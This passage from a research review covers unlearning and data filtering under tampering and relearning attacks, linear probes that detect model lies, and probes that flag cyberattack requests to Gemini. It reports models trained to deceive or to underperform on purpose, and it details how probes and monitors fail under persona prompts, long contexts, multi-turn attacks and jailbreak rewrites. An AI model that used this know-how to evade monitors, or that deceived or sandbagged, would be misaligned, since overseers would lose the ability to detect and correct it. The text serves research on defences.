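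NPO's 2% is partly due to the model losing the ability to write, rather than to more thorough forgetting. When asked about a risk of obtaining virus particles, it repeated a meaningless string. The damage went well beyond biology. On Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO model solved none of the mathematics word problems while the RMU model solved 90%, yet they scored 72% and 76% on MMLU. MMLU is the usual check for side effects, and it did not reveal that the NPO model had lost the ability to solve these problems.

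Multiple choice can miss this because it compares only the scores a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. One of the four always scores highest, even if the model would never write any of them. NPO had pushed all four letters down to similarly low scores, which made the choice close to random, while RMU had mostly changed their order.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A model that climbs from 25% to 40% after retraining may therefore have recovered only a test-taking habit, not knowledge of biology. Half of the altered Qwen models reached 53% to 79%, which is harder to explain this way. To limit the problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving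 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

### When rounding undoes the forgetting

Quantization produced the most uneven results. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first drew attention to the problem, reporting that models tended to recover forgotten text when stored with 4 bits per weight but hardly changed at 8 bits. Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern with NPO on the part of the MUSE benchmark where the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels. The model's score on questions about the books was 2.10 after unlearning, 2.12 after 8-bit quantization and 30.30 after 4-bit quantization.

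Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, explain why quantization can undo unlearning. Quantization rounds every weight to the nearest point on a grid, and the 4-bit grid is 16 times coarser than the 8-bit one. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the 4-bit grid has steps of 0.1 and the 8-bit grid has steps of about 0.006. When unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, the change disappears at 4 bits because both values round to 0.5, but at 8 bits they round to different points. Researchers usually keep unlearning changes small to protect the rest of the model, which makes rounding more likely to erase them.

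On WMDP, however, 4-bit quantization barely changed scores. NPO stayed at 28% and RMU went from 27% to 26%. The original finding therefore holds only for certain combinations of method and benchmark, and these two methods still lower WMDP scores after quantization. Fan and colleagues also found that 4-bit quantization made the RMU model worse at answering in general. Its score on the forgotten books fell from 24.44 to 8.16, and its score on the material it was supposed to keep fell from 59.55 to 25.84. The first drop alone could easily be mistaken for better forgetting.

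Since the cause is fairly clear, researchers have had some success in fixing it. Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights and put the unlearning into small added matrices, where they can make larger changes without breaking the model. For one method tested on the Harry Potter books at 4 bits, this moved a measure of leaked training data from −25.68 to −5.86, where 0 is ideal. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) gets a similar benefit by changing only the layers that matter most for the forget set. Neither team tested on WMDP, so both repairs have been shown to work only for forgetting particular texts, and they may not protect against relearning.

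### Tampering with eight methods

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods against 11 attacks, five that worked through prompts and six that tampered with the model's weights or activations. The table gives results for the best version of each of five methods. All columns are percentages except the last, which is a score out of 10 for long written answers.

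| Method | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff (divergence-driven) | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

The attackers succeeded against every method. The three methods left out of the table ended at 64% or 65% after tampering. Every fine-tuning attack took 16 steps or fewer, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Representation rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and general ability before the attacks, but that balance gave no indication of how long the forgetting would last.

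TAR, which its developers designed to resist tampering, appears to be the exception because its score rose only to 36%. But its long answers scored 1.2 out of 10, and Che and colleagues describe it as often struggling with basic fluency, so the 36% is weak evidence that it resists tampering.

This study is only partly independent of the Michigan State one. Both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and WMDP, six of the methods appear in both, and Fan and colleagues took many of their settings from the earlier paper. A third group reached the same conclusion about relearning in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). None of the well-known unlearning methods they tested prevented relearning of the WMDP biology material once the attackers had tried enough learning rates. Only some of those methods were presented as resistant to relearning, so for the others the test overturns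 what a reader might have assumed rather than what their developers wrote.

The prompt attacks were much less effective, with most methods staying below 40%, compared with 70% for the original model. So the claim that unlearning keeps knowledge from users partly holds if they can send only text. Even this may overstate the protection, because the prompt attacks were existing general-purpose ones, and defences often withstand those until someone adapts an attack to them. A company that keeps its weights secret can still learn something about its exposure to prompt attacks by tampering with its own model. On 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues trained or collected, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The same was true of 60 models when the comparison was with a private set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute.

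If an unlearned model knows some biology after retraining on biology papers, it may have learned this from the papers. Recovery after unrelated fine-tuning rules out this explanation for NPO, but not for methods like RMU that fail only under relearning. For those methods, the natural comparison is a model that never learned the subject. If that model needs far more training to reach the same score, the unlearned model must have had a head start.

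### Filtering the subject out before training

O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). For the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did much worse than an otherwise identical unfiltered model on the biology questions and about as well on everything else. In the most complex version, which used a second classifier to keep harmless documents from being removed, filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

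The team then trained the models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models treated with the best unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking (listed as representation rerouting in the table above). Filtering is therefore the main counterexample to the idea that removal never lasts. These results also suggest that in the earlier re-tests, where 16 steps were enough, the attackers were mostly recovering knowledge the models already had.

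A re-test from October 2026 complicates both conclusions. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained the released Deep Ignorance models on the biology benchmark for 293 updates. On questions held out from the training, the unfiltered model reached 60% and the filtered one 45%, as expected. The team then changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its outputs the same, and the changed model reached 54%. A comparable change to the unfiltered model slowed its learning, so that it reached only 43%, below the filtered model, even though it had seen all the hazardous text.

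These were short runs with three repetitions each, and the scores varied by several points between repetitions. The team also did not repeat the 10,000-step attack. But the result shows that the speed of relearning depends on more than the knowledge already in the model. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, and fast recovery is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seemed. The evidence from unrelated fine-tuning is less affected by this problem, because sentence pairs contain no virology for even a fast-learning model to pick up.

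*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) also reports a less than tenfold advantage for filtering out whole documents. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For its largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU. Removing individual medical words and phrases did much better, taking 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU.

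Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that about 0.1 million tokens of medical text were enough to undo document filtering in a model with 1 billion parameters. The Deep Ignorance attack used 300 million tokens, thousands of times more, but the two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, and a model might reach that point by picking up vocabulary and style, well before it could answer difficult questions. They also tested a possible improvement in which, while training on the filtered data, they regularly took a step that made the model worse at some of the removed documents. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone, and the added steps caused little loss of general ability.

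None of these amounts costs much money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance, at a computing cost of about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. They estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable training data.

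That condition may be the real protection. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands, and they expect good data to be the bottleneck. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and those are only a harmless proxy. Nobody knows how much data an attacker would need for the dangerous version. Present evidence supports only the narrower claim that filtering makes an attack harder for people who lack specialist data, and much less so for people who have it.

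Filtering also has drawbacks for the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it promising but lists its expense, its errors and the harm it can do to data quality. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that so much text is difficult to label accurately. The Deep Ignorance models were small, and trained too briefly to compete with other open models of their size, so they can't show how much filtering would harm a leading model.

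Filtering training data doesn't seem to work against harmful tendencies. Models can produce insults or go along with a dangerous request without any precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that another team's model, trained on data filtered for toxic content, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect filtering works for facts because relatively few documents contain them.

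Filtering the training data also does not stop a model from using information it is given later. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the passages defeated every defence tested. This weakness matters more as models become able to search the web. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), no safeguard against it yet survives tampering. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks the background might make poorer use of what it finds, but nobody appears to have tested this directly in large models.

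## Probes that detect lies from a model's activations

Lie detection researchers try to tell when a model's output contradicts knowledge it contains, without removing that knowledge. One common tool is a probe on the model's activations, which takes little compute to run and might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Most of the early evidence for lie probes came from models prompted to lie. Later tests allowed for the possibility that other lies look different in the activations.

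### How a lie probe is trained

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

This is logistic regression. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is high for examples labelled as lies and low for those labelled as honest.

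The best-known method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), and is described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). Each training fact appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same words both times instead of having the model write them. They ignore the last five tokens, so the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the sentence true or false. Because only the instruction differs, the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations. To score a new answer, the researchers average over its tokens.

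*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the resulting probe reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on deception it hadn't been trained on. The test cases included a trading agent that concealed its use of inside information and a model that deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warned that the threshold for flagging an answer was unstable. A small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies the probe caught.

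This warning proved important when Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to replicate the work at the UK AI Security Institute. The original probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing dataset, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The paper described setting that threshold from each answer's average score, but the released code seems to have pooled the scores of individual tokens. With the paper's method, the probe caught 73.2%. This corrects an error rather than restoring an assumption, but it means the later tests start from a lower catch rate than the published one. The error doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

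### Two answers under one prompt

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models that were playing a role. The researchers wrote prompts for 15 personas who deny established facts. Five could exist today, such as a flat-earther; five come from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five come from history, such as a medieval physician.

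Each persona got about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. For example, the Ptolemaic astronomer had to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. The team kept a question only if all three models gave the true answer as the assistant and the false one as the persona. That left 1,486 questions and 8,916 answers. One of the researchers checked them by hand.

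Most of the probes separated the false answers from the true ones well on Llama, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe that detected only which prompt was used would have scored perfectly.

To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the persona prompt. A model told that it is a staunch conspiracy theorist says in one case that the Moon landing was real, and in the other that the government filmed it in Hollywood. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama, including those from three further tests described below. One of the eight probes appears in two versions.

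| What the probe was trained on | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
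| Instruction pairs (an earlier method) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
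| Repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. It works by asking the model whether its last answer was a lie and reading the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". With the persona prompt, both probes tended to rate the true answer as the lie.

The DolusChat probe's score barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901, and stayed above 0.93 on both Gemma models. This may be because each pair of honest and dishonest answers in DolusChat, its training data, follows the same prompt, so the probe could not have learned to rely on the prompt alone.

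Inserted text isn't enough to explain the drop in the probes' scores. The researchers had inserted answers that the model would not have given in that context. To test whether this alone caused the drop, they put both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. In this test, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.991 and the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.819.

### Truth, likelihood and obedience

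A confounder is a feature that correlates with the target in the training data, so a method may track it instead of the target. Honest answers are usually also likely, believed by the speaker and in line with instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each of these three confounders by reversing its usual correlation with truth, so a probe that relies on the confounder should score below 0.5.

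In the likelihood test, the model sees many rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. By the final round, the model is more likely to give the false answer than the true one. In the persona belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt says the reply may agree or disagree with her. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format.

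Some probes did well on the first two tests. On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored far below chance on Llama except the one built from "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956. That score doesn't count as a success, because the same probe had ranked lies and truths backwards in the first persona comparison.

The researchers suggest that this happens because developers train models to be honest. A lie then breaks a rule, and the activations may represent lying and disobeying similarly. Probe training data can strengthen the link. In DolusChat, for example, honest answers repeat information from the prompt and dishonest ones contradict it.

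Jayabahu shows why researchers can't use such data to tell the two apart. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so training a "truth probe" is the same computation as training a "prescribed-answer probe" and gives the same weights. In conversations with rivals, the two answers are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

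Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to deceive rivals, which it did every time. A truth probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival conversations, almost perfectly inverted. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000, so the true bit was still readable, and an inverted probe isn't evidence that a model has hidden or lost the truth. However, the prompt stated the bit outright, and reading back a stated fact is probably easier than reading a belief. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

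Compliance can't fully explain the persona results. DolusChat had the worst compliance score on Llama but the smallest drop when both answers followed the persona prompt. Seven of the nine earlier versions also had compliance scores below 0.5 on Gemma 3, but only four did on Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

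### A repaired probe

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe. They started with simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, then added questions with instructions to answer wrongly. One prompt tells the model always to answer "No", then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers inserted both possible answers and labeled "Yes" as honest. In these added questions, the honest answer always breaks the instruction and is also the unlikely one.

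On Llama, this probe scored 0.980 with each answer under its own prompt and 0.976 with both answers under the persona prompt. It also scored 1.000 on all three confounder tests, which the team say is unsurprising because they designed the training data with those confounders in mind. The persona results are better evidence because no personas appeared in the training data.

The team also tested which changes mattered. The plain-text facts probe initially scored 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Reading the activations at the end of the answer, rather than at its last word, raised the score to 0.898. In a later step, adding the questions with forced wrong answers raised it to about 0.975 and increased the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. Much of the improvement on personas therefore came from changing where the probe read the activations, while the new data fixed the compliance problem.

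The repaired probe also worked on the Gemma models, where its average score never fell below 0.900. It did worse on some fictional personas, and its score fell to 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3. The researchers warn that many more confounders probably remain and that the probe may fail when one of them shifts. They tested only single-turn conversations. They also did not report what share of lies the probe catches at a fixed threshold, so it may still have the original probe's calibration problem.

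### Other kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Some of the models lie because a prompt tells them to, and others because of how researchers trained them. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues report in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) that probes trained on instruction pairs performed close to chance on most of the datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

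The hardest dataset consists mostly of false claims of ignorance, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe scored an AUROC of 0.12. A probe trained the same way on a middle layer had a high AUROC, which on its own would have suggested that the probe worked, but it flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

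Even a good ranking on this dataset can be misleading. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, so a rule that only checks for such a denial reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest answers with identical wording. They built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the identically worded lies and honest answers on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. When they set cutoffs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of their six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

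Some of the apparent failures may come from bad labels. Cooney and colleagues checked a Liars' Bench dataset in which models choose wrong answers to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. For Llama's answers, a checking model disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. Cooney and colleagues also suspect that about a third of WMDP's questions have wrong or ambiguous answers. They don't know how much these problems change the results.

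Different lies may also need different probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens they read. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Probes trained with the standard wording from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. The best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set targeting particular kinds of deception gave a mean of 0.797.

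The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it did on that dataset. When they instead chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. This supports matching probes to particular kinds of deception, but doing so requires knowing in advance how a model will lie.

In one of their examples, which resembles the compliance failure, the prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify true statements as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

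*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found a similar lack of transfer on a smaller Llama model. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on a dataset of deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on those datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations did contain the information. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe the main directions in which the training activations varied, and kept the 19 that seemed most likely to generalize. This raised the score on the second insider-trading dataset from 0.706 to 0.881, but the score on deliberate underperformance only from 0.606 to 0.662.

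In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors on Liars' Bench and found that more access to the model's layers did not always help with kinds of lie missing from the training data.

### Models that hold the belief they deny

Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to say something false. Cooney and colleagues point out that such a model may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may now believe it, or may have learned the phrase as a reflex, so a probe that finds no lie could be right.

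To get clearer cases, they trained 13 models that reason in writing before answering. One kind believes that the user is female. When asked to translate a diary entry into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word forms. It also reasons that it knows the user's gender when asked about it, but then answers that it doesn't. The team kept only training examples in which the written reasoning clearly showed the belief, then tested some of the models on new tasks. The two versions of the gender model acted on the belief in 60% and 78% of these tasks. Models trained to fail mathematics questions on purpose mentioned this plan in their reasoning on 94% of new questions.

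The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing at random would score 0.5. On prompted lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median of 0.85 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.81. On the trained models, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65, even though the team trained new probes for each model. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they kept some ability to rank lies above honest answers, but their thresholds no longer separated the two well.

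A comparison with an ordinary model, given the gender belief only through a prompt, suggests why each probe got worse. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was still at chance, so it fails on this sort of lie whether researchers induce it by training or prompting. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its drop on the trained models probably came from the training. A judge model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

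Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors, including the probes, tended to do better on the more capable models. The tests covered only prompted lies about trivia, where the researchers already knew the answers, so they provide little evidence about how well the detectors would work when a model is so much more capable than its overseer that the overseer can't check what it says.

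The probes described here failed without an attacker. Von Klinski and colleagues selected their questions by how the models answered, not by the probes' scores, so the persona results count as distribution shift. On the outcome scale, shift narrowed the claim for the Goldowsky-Dill probe to lies that resemble the explicit, prompted ones it detected well. Training a model against a probe can also degrade the probe.

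### Does role-play count as lying?

The persona results matter less if a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model playing a role may not be deceiving anyone, just as an actor who speaks a false line doesn't deceive the audience. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a well-known honesty benchmark in which it plays a secret service agent with a reason to mislead the President. Gemini gave a false statement but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing fiction.

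Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was honest. The researchers considered looking for known falsehoods instead of deception, but one would still have to decide whether a line of fiction is false and whether the model holds its usual belief.

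Von Klinski and colleagues reply by defining a lie relative to the default assistant. If a model consistently says one thing as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie, then contradicting that statement counts as a lie, even in character. They concede that such answers aren't clear examples of deception, but a user who gets false information can be harmed whatever the model's reason. This definition is sensible for a monitor that protects users from false information, but less suitable for one meant to catch a model plotting against its developers, because that monitor should probably ignore harmless fiction.

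Some evidence suggests that a model's usual beliefs survive role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures, such as Darwin, who held beliefs now known to be false. They found that prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on how their activations represented truth. Even when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character, the figures' false beliefs moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. But they measured this with truth probes trained on simple facts, which are the kind of tool in dispute. The similar plain-text facts probe in the table did only slightly better than chance on the persona answers from the same model.

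In the Nora test, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.993 on Llama, which means that it nearly always followed the facts over Nora's belief. This result counts against another possible defense of the probes, that their inverted scores are correct. On that defense, the probe may be right to flag a flat-earther's true statement that the Earth is round, because the statement contradicts the flat-earther's own belief.

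The objection also doesn't apply to the compliance test, which involves no persona. The researchers supplied the answers in that test, so a critic could still say that the model didn't lie. The same criticism would apply to the probe's training, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained it on supplied text too.

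## Misuse probes tested against both shift and attack

Developers also use probes to catch users who ask a model for help with something dangerous. Such requests are easier to label than lies, because an expert can usually recognize a harmful request without knowing what the model believes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. Anthropic said the method still needed testing against adaptive attacks.

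Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested the same probes on ordinary changes in the input and on attacks, so their results let us compare the two assumptions directly. The Google DeepMind team wanted to detect when users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify, because an engineer who wants to patch a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask almost the same question. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

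### Short training prompts, harder test prompts

The training set was small. Only 41 of its 3,175 examples were conversations in which an attack emerges over several turns, and none of the prompts was long. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and the activations for a set of prompts that long don't fit in the memory of the training chips.

The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that made the fewest errors on validation data, a separate set used for such choices. The same data determined the threshold above which a probe flags a prompt. The validation data contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts, so the team chose the threshold that minimized

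(5 × share of attacks missed + 50 × share of ordinary prompts flagged) / 55

With these weights, flagging one more of every 100 ordinary prompts is as bad as missing ten more of every 100 attacks. Attacks are very rare in real traffic, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect far more innocent users than attackers. The team was more willing to tolerate false alarms on harmless questions about security, so it gave them a weight of only 2 when scoring the final tests.

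The team then kept the thresholds fixed while changing the inputs. For the long-context attacks, it put a harmful request before, after or among whole code repositories. The multi-turn attacks begin innocently and become malicious. For the known jailbreaks, the team modified the short attacks using published tricks, such as adding a string of characters to the end. For the red-team prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as part of a story, and another model checked that the answer was still harmful.

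The table shows false negative rates as percentages. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify each request itself, which costs over 10,000 times as much as running a probe.

| Test set | Linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe trained on long prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 13.69 | 9.98 | 9.40 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
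| Long-context attacks | 99.13 | 87.88 | 1.34 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32 | 35.91 | 29.34 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.40 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Red-team prompts | 47.56 | 43.39 | 35.50 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The linear probe did worst on long prompts, missing nearly every attack hidden in one. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed only 3.03% of these attacks, a lower rate than for short ones. But on the red-team prompts it did little better than the linear probe, missing 183 of 431 compared with 205, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

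The known jailbreaks count as distribution shift here because nobody chose them for getting past these probes. The red-team prompts count as a mild form of adversarial optimization. The team used an automated search to improve the instructions for rewriting attacks, and counted a rewritten attack as a success only if it got past a monitor and drew a harmful answer.

### Why a maximum over windows helps

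The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each token of a 500-token harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the average is 1.5, and the probe would flag it at a threshold of 0. If the prompt has a million tokens, the average is −0.9975, almost the same as the −1 that harmless code would get.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can outweigh the request even if each gets a small weight. The probe missed 87.88% of the long-context attacks.

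The selected probe considers ten tokens at a time. For the window that ends at token t, it computes

window score = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, for j from t − 9 to t

where vⱼ is the token's score and αⱼ its learned weight. It then takes the highest window score in the prompt. In the example above, a window inside the harmful request scores 4 however much code surrounds it. The real probe does this with ten separate sets of weights and scores.

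The drawback of using a maximum is that adding text can never lower it, so a longer harmless prompt has more chances to be flagged for a few words that look harmful. One design that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe mostly avoided this problem, flagging 1.23% of the same prompts and 0.7% of ordinary short ones.

Training the attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, cutting its miss rate to 1.34%. But the activations had to move in and out of memory throughout training, so training took 22 times the resources. The windows achieved nearly the same result without any long training data. They seem to fix a problem specifically with length, because they gave no advantage when Kramár and colleagues tried the designs on a second model, Gemma 2 9B. Those tests used public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news, with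 test examples that resembled the training examples.

The shift to multi-turn attacks was harder to repair. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of these attacks, and training on long prompts made little difference.

### Could a better design also fix the red-team misses?

Some other designs did much better on the red-team prompts. When the team used the selected probe's highest single-token scores instead of its window averages, the probe missed 22.97% of them. But its false alarm rate on harmless short security questions rose from 6.71% to 12.75%, and its results varied much more between training runs, which is why the team didn't select this version. Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises a program and keeps the best versions. It missed 27.61% of the red-team prompts and flagged only 0.1% of ordinary short prompts. Architecture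 can therefore help against these attacks, although the best usable designs still missed more than one in five.

Two designs missed far fewer red-team prompts but flagged most of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A linear probe with a moving average, a design from Anthropic's earlier work, missed 14.15% of the prompts and flagged 75.41% of the conversations. The other design missed 3.94% and flagged 70.49%. The false alarm rates are imprecise because the test seems to have had only 61 conversations (all its percentages are multiples of 1/61). Even so, a company could hardly use a monitor that flags most harmless conversations about security.

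The choice of threshold also matters here, though much less for the repair for long prompts than for the results against red-teaming. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which leads to higher thresholds. With that weighting, the selected probe missed 69.61% of the red-team prompts and the linear probe missed 83.06%. The two better designs missed 53.13% and 60.09%, so they kept most of their lead over the selected probe. On long-context attacks, the selected probe still missed only 9.96%, while the linear probe missed all of them.

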